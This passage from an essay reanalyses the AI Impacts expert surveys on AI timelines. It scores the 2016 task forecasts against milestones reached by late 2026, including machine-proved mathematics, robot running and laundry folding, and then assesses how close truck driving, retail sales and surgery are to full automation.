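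He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. Suppose two people put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. If the lower forecast changes to 0.1%, a tenfold drop, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds, expressed as a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This method is attractive if extreme forecasts should be taken literally, but it fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many respondents did. A single answer of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%.

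His clearest improvement is to show how much respondents disagree. The original charts include a random selection of individual curves and a narrow band around the average. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so it narrows as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. A casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

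Adamczewski therefore shades only the middle half of the forecasts. For automation by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a probability below 1% and another quarter above 60%. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. The survey didn't ask about 2103, so those figures come from the fitted curves. The curve for a person who gave a 90% chance within 30 years would be very close to 100% by 2103, even though that person never claimed certainty. A reader of Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), a post about the reanalysis, took the 100% as a claim of certainty and objected that people who made it hardly seemed to be experts. Grilo agreed that they were probably overconfident.

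Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of the 50% date, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is good advice for the original curves too.

### One curve for two questions

Combining the HLMI and FAOL answers is the most debatable of the four changes. Far more people answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski drew repeatedly from the FAOL answers until both questions had equal weight. Without this step, 69% of the answers would have been to the HLMI question.

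He argues that the two questions are so alike that they should in principle receive the same answer, so differences between their answers are much like those between the fixed-year and fixed-probability forms, which the survey team already combines. He also thinks that people will remember only one number, and that publishing two lets them choose the one they prefer. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, he found seven that mentioned either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that people who report the survey tend to leave out the later FAOL date.

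The comparison with the two forms has a weakness, because fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions are about the same event by design, whereas HLMI and FAOL have different definitions and respondents may have had different events in mind. No group of respondents gave the combined date, 2073, as its answer to any question, and if respondents did have different events in mind, the combined curve doesn't forecast either one.

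Even if the two questions describe the same event, averaging helps only when their errors partly cancel. If one wording misleads people and the other doesn't, the average is less accurate than the answers to the better wording. Equal weights are a neutral choice for someone who can't tell which wording is better, but they aren't a finding of the survey. Adding a third wording would change the combined date again.

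A combined figure also hides how large the disagreement is. AI Impacts reported that in 2016, respondents given fixed years put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 10%, but the chance that all occupations would be automatable by then at 0.01%. The average is about 5%, which doesn't show that one group thought the event practically impossible in that time.

Adamczewski accepts that the separate results should remain available, and is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement. The combined forecast is useful to someone who needs a single planning assumption and has no reason to prefer either question. It shouldn't replace the two dates, because the gap between them is one of the survey's main findings.

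### A forecast from past progress

The survey's third way of reaching a date is to extrapolate from past progress, without asking anyone to predict a year. Respondents name the area of AI they have worked in longest, say how long they have worked in it, and estimate how much of the gap to human-level performance the area has closed in that time. If someone has worked on speech recognition for 5 years and thinks the field has closed a quarter of the gap, closing all of it would take 20 years at the same pace, so 15 remain.

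In 2023 the median result of this calculation was 19 years. Grace and colleagues point out that this is fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI, and much shorter than the 93 years for FAOL. But their paper's formula divides the time worked by the fraction of the gap closed, which gives the total time since the respondent started, not the time left. If the 19 years are such a total, the remaining wait is shorter than the comparison suggests, because the median respondent had already worked in the area for 5 years.

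The calculation also assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. If progress in the speech example was twice as fast in the second half of the 5 years and continued at that speed, the remaining three-quarters of the gap would take about 11 years instead of 15.

Low estimates of progress make the projected time much longer. If the same person thought the field had closed only 5% of the gap, the total would be 100 years. Three respondents said there had been no progress, which would have meant dividing by zero, so the team replaced their answers with a tiny positive number. Using the median keeps such cases from distorting the overall result, but each projection still depends on a rough judgement of how far away human-level performance is.

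It is also unclear how the median of these projections relates to HLMI. By the median date, half of the respondents would see their own areas reach human level, whereas HLMI covers every task. Some areas, such as speech recognition, are abilities, while others, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), are methods. A few very successful methods might be enough to automate everything while most other methods remained far from human level. Conversely, progress in all the respondents' areas could still leave out tasks that none of them study.

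## How the forecasts for single tasks have fared

Most of the 50% dates forecast for single tasks in 2016 have now passed, so these forecasts are easier to test than those for HLMI or full automation of labour (FAOL), which nobody can yet check against events.

### The score in 2023

In February 2023, Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 forecasts for all 32 tasks. He used the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions and left out the fixed-years questions because the earliest year they covered was 2026. He checked whether any lab had publicly done each task by then. If one had, he followed the survey's definition and counted the task as feasible by February 2022, about five and a half years after the survey.

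He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been reached and estimated that the forecasts implied about nine. The judgements were partly subjective, and his 90% confidence interval ran from 7 to 15.

The total could be about right even if the forecasts for particular tasks were bad, so he also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of a penalty given to each forecast. The penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The AI researchers scored 0.21.

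The researchers' score of 0.21 is only slightly better than they would have got by answering 50% every time. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that Levermore judged to have been met, would also have scored 0.21, although nobody knew that share in 2016. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. He tried only one shuffle, though, and with his method the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

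Six tasks account for about 70% of the total penalty. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the question. Respondents had given Python coding a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he counted the forecast as 10%, and the penalty when machines succeeded was 0.81. The same happened with the other five tasks, which were transcribing speech, making a video of a scene from a new angle, explaining moves in computer games and answering two kinds of open-ended question. Finer interpolation would have reduced the penalty somewhat.

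The researchers were too optimistic about other tasks. They had given machines at least an even chance of folding laundry, playing StarCraft, playing new levels of Angry Birds and learning Atari games in 20 minutes, but Levermore judged that machines had done none of these to the required standard. He concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

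These errors roughly cancelled out. The score would have been 0.25 if every forecast had been 1.2 times later, and 0.24 if every forecast had been 1.2 times sooner. But such small differences depend heavily on individual verdicts. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, Levermore counted the history essay as not met. Counting it as met would have worsened the researchers' score by 0.025, to about 0.24.

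### Eleven milestones in December 2026

Much more has happened since that scoring. The table covers eleven milestones, two of which the survey team added in 2023. The 2016 dates are 2016 plus the waiting times in the 2017 paper. Grace and colleagues published the 2023 dates for single tasks only in charts, so the table gives ranges based on the text of their paper and the order of the tasks in the charts. The verdicts use the survey's test of feasibility.

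| Milestone | Standard in brief | 2016 50% date | 2023 50% date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Level of a fluent but untrained bilingual | 2024 | 2028 or earlier | GPT-4 about level with junior professionals, 2024 | Met |
| History essay | High grades, passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | 2028 or earlier | Teachers rated ChatGPT's essays above students' essays, 2023 | Met |
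| Simple Python code | Readable code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2024 | 2028 or earlier | Language models could do this by early 2023 | Met |
| Putnam competition | Level of the best human entrants | 2050 | 2033 or earlier | 118 of 120 points on the 2024 problems, November 2025 | Met |
| Publishable theorems | Routine and autonomous, including the choice of theorems | 2059 | 2033–2047 | Hundreds of open problems solved since September 2026, with varying human guidance | Arguable |
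| Long-unsolved problem | One from a list, without further human input | – | After 2047 | Euler and Navier–Stokes, September 2026; Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Met |
| Top 40 song | Good enough for the US Top 40, as an audio file | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | First place in a country download chart, November 2025 | Arguable |
| Bestseller | Novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* list | 2049 | 2033 or earlier | Expert readers preferred short machine-written passages, 2025 | Arguable |
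| Folding laundry | Quality and speed of a typical shop employee | 2022 | 2033 or earlier | Napkins at about 60% of human speed, 2025 | Arguable |
| 5 km race | Faster than the fastest runners, on two legs | 2028 | 2033 or earlier | Half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, April 2026 | Met |
| House wiring | New home, without further human input | – | 2033–2047 | No known demonstration | Not met |

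The 2016 forecast for translation was about right. Levermore judged that machines had not reached the milestone in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. In 2024 Jianhao Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior professional translators, though it did worse in languages with less training data. The survey set a lower standard than junior professional work, so machines had probably reached this milestone by 2024.

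AI could write the essay earlier than expected. In a 2023 study by Steffen Herbold and colleagues, teachers rated argumentative essays by ChatGPT higher than those by secondary-school students. These weren't history essays, but a school history essay requires much the same skills. The verdict in the table assumes that an essay has to pass only detectors of copied text, not of machine-written prose.

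The song and the bestseller are harder to judge because the survey asks only whether the work is good enough. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the AI-generated act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart, so this doesn't prove that the song could have reached the Top 40, but it does show that some people will pay for machine-made music. The milestone doesn't rule out human help, so it hardly matters how much the person behind the act contributed.

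The best evidence on fiction comes from a 2025 study in which Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked trained writers and AI models to imitate well-known authors. Expert readers preferred the human versions when the models worked only from instructions and examples, but preferred the machine's version after the researchers further trained a model on an author's complete works. The passages were at most a few hundred words long, so the study didn't test plot or characters over a 300-page novel, though a short story would also meet the milestone.

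Progress in robotics has been uneven. At the Beijing half-marathon for humanoid robots, the winning time fell from 2 hours 40 minutes in 2025 to 50 minutes 26 seconds in 2026, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace a robot would run 5 km in about 12 minutes, compared with 12 minutes 49 seconds for the fastest human on the road. The robot didn't race the best human runners over 5 km, but the survey asks only when a robot could beat them, so this milestone came about two years before the date forecast in 2016.

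Respondents had expected robots to fold laundry six years before they managed the race, but laundry has proved harder. In April 2025 the company Dyna Robotics had a robot fold more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, at about 60% of human speed by the company's account. Napkins are much easier to fold than shirts, and the milestone requires full human speed. But robots have improved quickly, and a top lab might be able to close the gap within a year, so the verdict is "arguable". Wiring a house is harder still, since the robot would have to run cables through the walls of an unfamiliar building and leave the wiring safe, without help.

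### Mathematics came decades early

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 the median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam contestants by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. Solutions to those problems were already online, so some of the model's score could have come from memorised solutions. Results from 2026 leave little doubt that machines can match the best contestants.

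Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes how quickly those results came. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem solved by such a model. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. In October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude.

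The Riemann hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after checking it with several independent programs.

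In 2023 respondents had estimated that the chance of solving such a problem would not reach 50% until after 2047. The error was not limited to AI researchers, since other forecasters did little better with much more recent information. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a week before the announcement the forecast on the site Metaculus was still for a proof in 2035, and about a month before it the mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050". Understanding AI adds that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

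### How much human input the proofs took

The milestone on long-unsolved problems requires a machine to solve one from a list "without more input from humans", and the Riemann proof doesn't meet that condition. In the letter that thezvi quotes, Alpöge says he had Claude combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. He then found the corresponding setting for the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude "far" outpaced him only after that. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its* (2026) similarly reports that he directed the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

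Claude clearly contributed a great deal, but choosing the approach is often the hardest part of a proof, and we can't tell from Alpöge's account whether Claude would have found the same approach alone. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, because it wrote the rules before systems like Claude existed.

The work on Navier–Stokes is closer to what the milestone describes. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It gave different groups different versions of each problem, so that some looked for a proof and others for a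 disproof. This much is compatible with the milestone, because the official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem already contains the four versions. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said of the problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

After the agents had solved a related problem, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the related solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. The group that found the solution had received such help and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found the solution 88 hours after the first agents started.

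Read literally, these interventions count as further human input. But according to OpenAI, the staff mainly decided where to direct effort, and the ideas they passed on came from the agents. A leading lab could probably automate those decisions within a year, which is all the survey's definition of "feasible" requires.

The related regularity problem for the Euler equations is an even better example. It asks whether a fluid without viscosity (internal friction) or any outside force can break down in the same way. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, before the staff moved the others to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI describes no guidance along the way and writes that the result surprised its researchers. This problem was also long-standing, so the milestone was probably met in September 2026 even if the Navier–Stokes solution doesn't count.

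The agents may have had some indirect human help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the AI-assisted work on these equations relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built solutions that broke down, but only by applying an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Using published work shouldn't disqualify a machine, since human mathematicians do the same.

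Unpublished work would be a more serious problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related questions for most of a year, partly with OpenAI's products. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly and that the two teams proved different results about the Euler equations.

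### Whether machines routinely prove publishable theorems

The older milestone on mathematical research is in some ways more demanding. It requires a machine to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" that are good enough for top journals, and also to generate "the theorems to prove".

Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing open problems solved with AI since September 2026. That number suggests that machines now prove theorems routinely, though it doesn't separate problems that a machine solved alone from those where a mathematician guided it, as Alpöge did.

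Many of the best-known results also answer questions that people had posed long before. A result from August 2026 is a partial exception. Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't do so at the time, but it found a different result as an "unintended byproduct". It then offered to write a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* calls the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers. The result shows that a model can arrive at a theorem nobody asked for, but one example doesn't show that this happens routinely.

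Whether the results are publishable depends on whether the standard applies to the theorem or to the paper. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed that the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was correct but found it very hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof he received for the Euler equations "the most horrendous I have ever read". A top journal might well send such a manuscript back for rewriting.

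In the milestone, however, "publishable" describes the theorems, and a theorem that settles a Millennium problem would be publishable in any leading journal. The remaining doubt is mainly about how often machines choose good questions themselves. The milestone may well have been met, so "arguable" is a cautious verdict.

### Fiction before mathematics

In 2016, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel in 2049 and prove publishable theorems in 2059. By 2023, they expected the novel roughly two decades before the theorems. The gap grew even between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Among people who answered the fixed-probabilities question, the date for the novel moved about six years earlier, with a margin of error running from roughly two to ten years earlier. The date for theorems didn't move, though its margin of error was about seven years in each direction.

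Contrary to the forecasts, by December 2026 machines had solved some of the hardest known problems in mathematics, while it was still unclear whether they could write a bestseller.

The order, with novels before theorems, probably made sense to people in October 2023. ChatGPT had been available for less than a year, and it wrote fluent prose but made mistakes in simple arithmetic. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) had also included a bestselling novel among its near-term milestones.

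This reasoning left out how much easier it is to check a proof than a novel. A computer can verify each step of a proof written in Lean, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work. No program can reliably tell whether a novel is good, and human readers are slow and disagree with each other. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, similarly expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test".

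The wording of the milestones also explains part of the gap between the forecasts. A single short story could meet the bestseller milestone, but the theorem milestone requires regular success without help. The survey asked each respondent about only four tasks, so few could have compared the two questions.

Respondents could consistently date the long-unsolved problem after HLMI, as they did. Human workers had failed to solve these problems for decades, so a machine could outperform all of them and still fail. By contrast, mathematicians regularly prove publishable theorems, and respondents dated that milestone before HLMI.

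The forecast was still badly wrong about how AI would develop. It predicted that machines would be able to do everything people do before they solved these problems, but machines solved them while robots still had trouble doing laundry.

### Future dates for tasks already done

Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that 15 had later forecast dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while three had earlier ones. They kept every task from 2016 in the later surveys, including any they might have considered done, and respondents still gave those tasks future dates. In February 2023, for example, Levermore judged that machines could already write simple Python code and play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Eight months later, the combined forecast still put both in the future.

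Some of this results from the method. The fitted curves start at 0% on the day of the survey, so they cannot give a 50% date in the past. Suppose someone is certain that a machine can already write a sorting program, and answers 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A curve that reaches 50% after one year fits those answers about as well as one that reaches it after four.

This also makes the "15 of 18" less surprising. The 2017 paper's main chart showed exactly 18 tasks, probably the ones that Grace and colleagues compared. The 2016 forecasts for four of them (Angry Birds, poker, laundry and StarCraft) were for 2022 or earlier, so by October 2023 those dates could only move later. Another six tasks had dates of 2024 or 2025, which left very little room to move earlier. The bestseller and the Putnam competition had plenty of room, and both moved from about 2050 to 2033 or earlier.

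The comparison between 2022 and 2023 is less affected by this problem, and it shows the opposite. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier predicted dates in the second, and the average date moved one year earlier. The second survey took place over a year after the first, so the average predicted wait shrank by more than two years.

The curves don't fully explain the 2023 forecasts. If they did, the tasks that machines could already do would all have come first. Python coding did come first of the 39 tasks, and poker and transcribing speech were near the top. But explaining a machine's moves in computer games came 28th, behind the bestseller and laundry tasks, although Levermore had counted it as done. Respondents must have had a higher standard in mind or not known what systems could do.

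Both are plausible. The milestone requires explanations that feel "concise and complete to a layman" for any game that a machine plays well. Levermore could reasonably decide from a few good examples that it had been met, and a respondent who had seen a chatbot explain an illegal chess move could reasonably disagree. People may also raise their standards once they have used a system and seen its mistakes. A machine that answered open-ended questions would have seemed remarkable in 2016 even if it was sometimes wrong, but by 2023 people mostly noticed its errors.

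Respondents may also have forgotten the definition of "feasible" and pictured a product they had used or a published result. That would make their dates too late even if they understood the technology. The survey didn't ask respondents what they had pictured, so it can't show which explanation matters most.

### Whether to change the dates for all tasks

HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last task they learn. The mathematics forecasts were decades too late, but the HLMI date needn't move by as much. Suppose a forecaster expected theorem proving in 2045, house wiring in 2040 and everything else sooner. If machines learn to prove theorems in 2026, 19 years early, the forecaster's HLMI date moves only five years, from 2045 to 2040. If the forecaster had expected wiring last, the date wouldn't change at all.

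By this reasoning, slow progress in robotics matters more than fast progress in mathematics. Automated laundry is already at least a few years later than forecast, and wiring a house seems much harder to automate. *Understanding AI* raises a similar doubt about office work, suggesting that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

By 2026, a forecast for 2050 can be proved wrong only if the event has already happened, which would make the forecast too late. Long-range forecasts will therefore seem too cautious at first, even if they are well calibrated. A fairer test is how likely respondents thought these events were by now. In 2016 the median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would produce publishable theorems within ten years, and a lower chance that they would succeed in the Putnam competition. Machines have since matched the best Putnam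 contestants and may well have reached the theorem milestone too. But both forecasts concern mathematics and probably failed for the same reason, so they shouldn't count as two independent surprises.

The strongest reason to expect HLMI sooner is that progress in mathematics may speed up progress elsewhere. AI research involves a lot of mathematics and programming, and its results are often easy to test. If machines can do much of that research, they could help solve the problems that hold back robots. Understanding AI describes this as possible but uncertain. Even with faster research, building robots and testing them in real houses would take time.

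The respondents' predicted dates are also outdated, since even the newest were given before any of the mathematical results of 2026 and before a robot beat the human half-marathon record. Respondents moved the HLMI date much earlier after ChatGPT appeared, so they would probably move it earlier again if surveyed now.

On balance, the record supports moving the date for HLMI earlier, but by much less than the errors in the mathematics forecasts suggest. Someone who gave HLMI a 10% chance by the early 2030s has good reason to raise that figure, because AI has done tasks within a year that looked decades away. There is much less reason to lower the chance that HLMI takes until the 2060s or later, since a few physical tasks that remain hard to automate would be enough to delay it.

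## Forecasts for whole occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher

Besides dates for single tasks, respondents to the survey estimate dates for four whole occupations, just before they estimate one for full automation of labour (FAOL). In 2016, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do a truck driver's whole job by 2027, a date that has almost arrived.

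### How the dates moved

The table shows the 50% dates. Grace and colleagues published the 2022 and 2023 dates for occupations only in charts, so those entries are approximate. They are based on the text of the journal paper, the order of the milestones in its charts and the preprint's waiting times for tasks with similar dates. The 2016 range for AI researcher comes from separate forecasts by people who had studied in Europe, North America and Asia.

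| Occupation | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Change since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | Mid- to late 2030s | About 2035 | Later |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Mid- to late 2030s | 2033–2035 | Later |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Later than the 2023 date | After 2053 | Later |
| AI researcher | Between 2096 and 2140 | About 25 years after the 2023 date | After the surgeon, before 2116 | Earlier |

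The forecast dates for all four occupations moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. According to AI Impacts, the date for AI researcher moved 25 years earlier. Among people who answered the fixed-probabilities question, the date for surgeon moved about six years earlier and the date for retail salesperson about three and a half, while the date for truck driver barely moved.

Researchers seem to have kept predicting that truck driving was about a decade from automation, with an expected wait of 11 years in 2016 and about 12 in 2023. Setbacks in the industry probably explain why the wait didn't shorten. Starsky Robotics closed in 2020, and in the months before the 2023 survey, Embark Trucks sold itself and Waymo paused its work on trucks.

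Forecasts also differed by region. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had studied in Asia expected a 10-year wait for the retail salesperson, compared with 20 years among those who had studied in North America. For AI researcher, respondents who had studied in Europe expected 80 years and the North American group expected 124. Only 97 people answered these questions, so each regional figure depends on a few dozen answers at most.

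Respondents to the 2022 survey estimated the probability that machines would be able to do an entire job within 50 years. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) charts their answers, which were about 90% for truck drivers, 80% for retail salespeople and 50% for surgeons. The accompanying note wrongly describes the last figure as half of surgeries and surgeons' roles becoming automated. Someone could answer 50% and still expect machines to do nearly all surgery by then, if they were unsure whether machines could do one remaining part of the job.

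The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire also specified which version of each job to consider by asking about "present-day occupations". If truck drivers eventually become supervisors of driverless fleets, the comparison is still with the job drivers did at the time of the survey. This matters most for AI researchers, whose work has already changed a great deal.

### Truck driver

A truck driver's main task is driving, and machines can now do that on some roads. In May 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver. The truck's manufacturer soon asked Aurora to put someone back in the front seat, but only as an observer. By January 2026 Aurora's trucks had covered 250,000 driverless miles by its own count, and it was preparing a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. A human driver would have to stop on the way, because US rules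 require 10 hours of rest after at most 11 hours of driving. Another company, Kodiak, runs trucks with empty cabs on private oilfield roads in West Texas.

These conditions are favourable because the companies choose the routes and map them in advance, and most are in the south-western United States, where snow is rare. Aurora started with daytime trips in good weather and added night driving in July 2025. A long-distance driver may also have to cross a mountain pass in a blizzard or reverse into a cramped loading bay in an unfamiliar city.

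Aurora's staff can also remotely advise a driverless truck that encounters something confusing, such as an unusual layout of roadworks, though they don't steer it. The survey requires unaided machines, so read literally, truck driving wouldn't be automatable even if one person could look after 100 trucks and save a company 99% of the labour of driving.

Much of the remaining work happens while the truck is parked. Drivers check the brakes and tyres, connect trailers, secure loads and sort out mistakes with warehouse staff. On driverless routes, trained inspectors examine the truck before it leaves, and human drivers often bring the trailer to a terminal near the highway. If a truck breaks down, US rules require the driver to set out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes of stopping, which a driverless truck can't do. Regulators refused Aurora an exemption in late 2024, but in October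 2025 they allowed it to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Other parts of the job may have similarly simple solutions, though loading mixed freight probably doesn't.

It is also hard to show that driverless trucks drive better than people. Large trucks in the United States have somewhat under two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If the human rate were exactly two, a driverless fleet would need to cover about 150 million miles without a fatal crash before its owner could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. That is 600 times the distance Aurora had reported by January 2026. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rates could be compared sooner, but a fleet that avoids small collisions could still be worse in rare, dangerous situations.

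Truck driving is close to automatable on good highways, but not as a whole job. A convincing demonstration of full automation would be a driverless fleet that did a haulage company's ordinary mix of work in every season, with fewer crashes and lower total costs than human drivers. Those costs would have to include the inspectors and terminal staff, or preferably the machines that replaced them. The 2016 survey's forecast of 2027 looks too early for this, though it was a good forecast for highway driving. The 2023 survey's forecast of about 2035 is more plausible.

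### Retail salesperson

The familiar automation in shops mostly handles payment, which is a small part of a retail salesperson's job. US labour statistics count cashiers separately. A retail salesperson's main skill is finding out what customers want and helping them choose.

Language models are well suited to this part of the work. They can draw on the whole catalogue, answer in dozens of languages and compare products for as long as a customer wants. But selling also requires commercial judgement. In spring 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office, with people doing the physical work. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold items below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. By December 2025 a newer version had largely stopped losing money, though staff could still persuade it to consider bad deals. That improvement took well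 under a year, so commercial judgement is unlikely to delay automation for long.

Even checkout has been difficult to automate. Amazon's "Just Walk Out" system uses cameras and sensors to work out what customers have taken, so they can leave without stopping to pay. Amazon removed it from its larger US grocery shops in 2024, and in January 2026 announced that it would close all its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops. The closures show that doing without cashiers wasn't enough to make a chain of shops succeed, but they don't show that the technology failed, since Amazon still sells it to other businesses.

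Stocking shelves is a better test of the physical work. In Japan, robots from the company Telexistence refill drinks in a few hundred convenience stores. In 2025 the news site Rest of World reported that workers in Manila monitored the robots and took control through virtual-reality headsets when one dropped a bottle or got stuck, which happened about 4% of the time. Bottles and cans are also among the easiest goods to handle, because they are rigid and come in a few standard shapes. Staff in a clothing shop have to find the right size, retrieve a jumper from the wrong pile, clear the fitting rooms and refold what customers have unfolded.

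Cost is a bigger obstacle to automating retail sales than the other three occupations. Retail sales workers in the United States earn about $17 an hour, and one person can switch between stocking shelves, folding clothes and advising customers within a minute. A shop might need a separate machine for each task, and each would be idle most of the day. A general-purpose robot could do all three, but it would save money only if it cost less than about $17 an hour to buy, run and repair.

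Online shops complicate the comparison because they already sell enormous quantities of goods without a salesperson. Machines arguably did much of the job before the first survey if it means getting suitable products to customers, but a website does none of it if it means serving people in a shop. The survey doesn't settle which definition applies, and some respondents may have had online shopping in mind when they gave early dates.

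A retail chain could test the narrower version of the job fairly directly by removing the sales staff, including any remote operators, from randomly chosen shops and comparing sales, returns, theft and complaints with those of its other shops. Customers who prefer human staff would distort the result, since that preference doesn't count in the survey's test. No chain seems close to running such a test across a full range of goods. The retail salesperson's job is probably further from automation than truck driving, because the physical work is more varied and the wages are lower, although respondents in 2023 predicted a slightly earlier date for it.

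### Surgeon

A surgeon's central skill is operating, and in most "robotic surgery" the surgeon still does it, controlling every movement of the instruments from a console. Audrey Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 surgical robots that US regulators had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They found that 86% only assisted the surgeon and three reached "conditional autonomy", in which the robot can carry out a plan the surgeon has approved.

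Machines already cut some patients by themselves in this limited sense. In Aquablation, a treatment for an enlarged prostate, the surgeon makes the important decisions beforehand and marks the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image. A robot then removes it precisely with a jet of water while the surgeon watches and can stop it at any time.

Research systems go further. In 2022 Hamed Saeidi and colleagues reported that their robot had joined two ends of intestine by keyhole surgery in four live pigs, and that its stitches were more consistent than those of experienced surgeons. People prepared the animals, and an operator chose between plans the robot generated.

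In July 2025 Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described a robot that had learned from videos of surgeons operating. It performed a 17-step phase of gallbladder removal that includes placing clips and cutting between them. The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders it had not seen before and corrected its own mistakes, though it was slower than a surgeon. The organs came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

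Eight successes are encouraging but are weak evidence of safety. A robot that failed in 30% of operations would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Human surgeons injure a major bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. Researchers would need to see about 1,000 operations without such an injury to be confident that a robot did at least as well.

Operating is only part of a surgeon's job. Surgeons also decide whether a patient should have an operation, explain the risks, change the plan when they find something unexpected and deal with complications afterwards. Language models might take over many of the decisions and explanations before robots can operate. The hardest part to automate will probably be recovering from rare emergencies, such as sudden heavy bleeding. A robot that can't handle these will still need a surgeon nearby, even if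 it does 99% of an operation perfectly.

This makes the survey's test difficult to carry out on patients. No hospital would remove the supervising surgeon without good evidence that the machine was safe alone. But researchers could record every time a surgeon took over and check whether it helped the patient. If robots treated unselected patients across the main branches of surgery at a lower total cost, and takeovers almost never helped, the occupation would be very nearly automatable. Nothing so far is close to this. Robots are learning quickly from video, so a date after 2053 may still be too late, but surgery is the only one of the four occupations for which the evidence gives little reason to reject the respondents' forecast.

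### AI researcher

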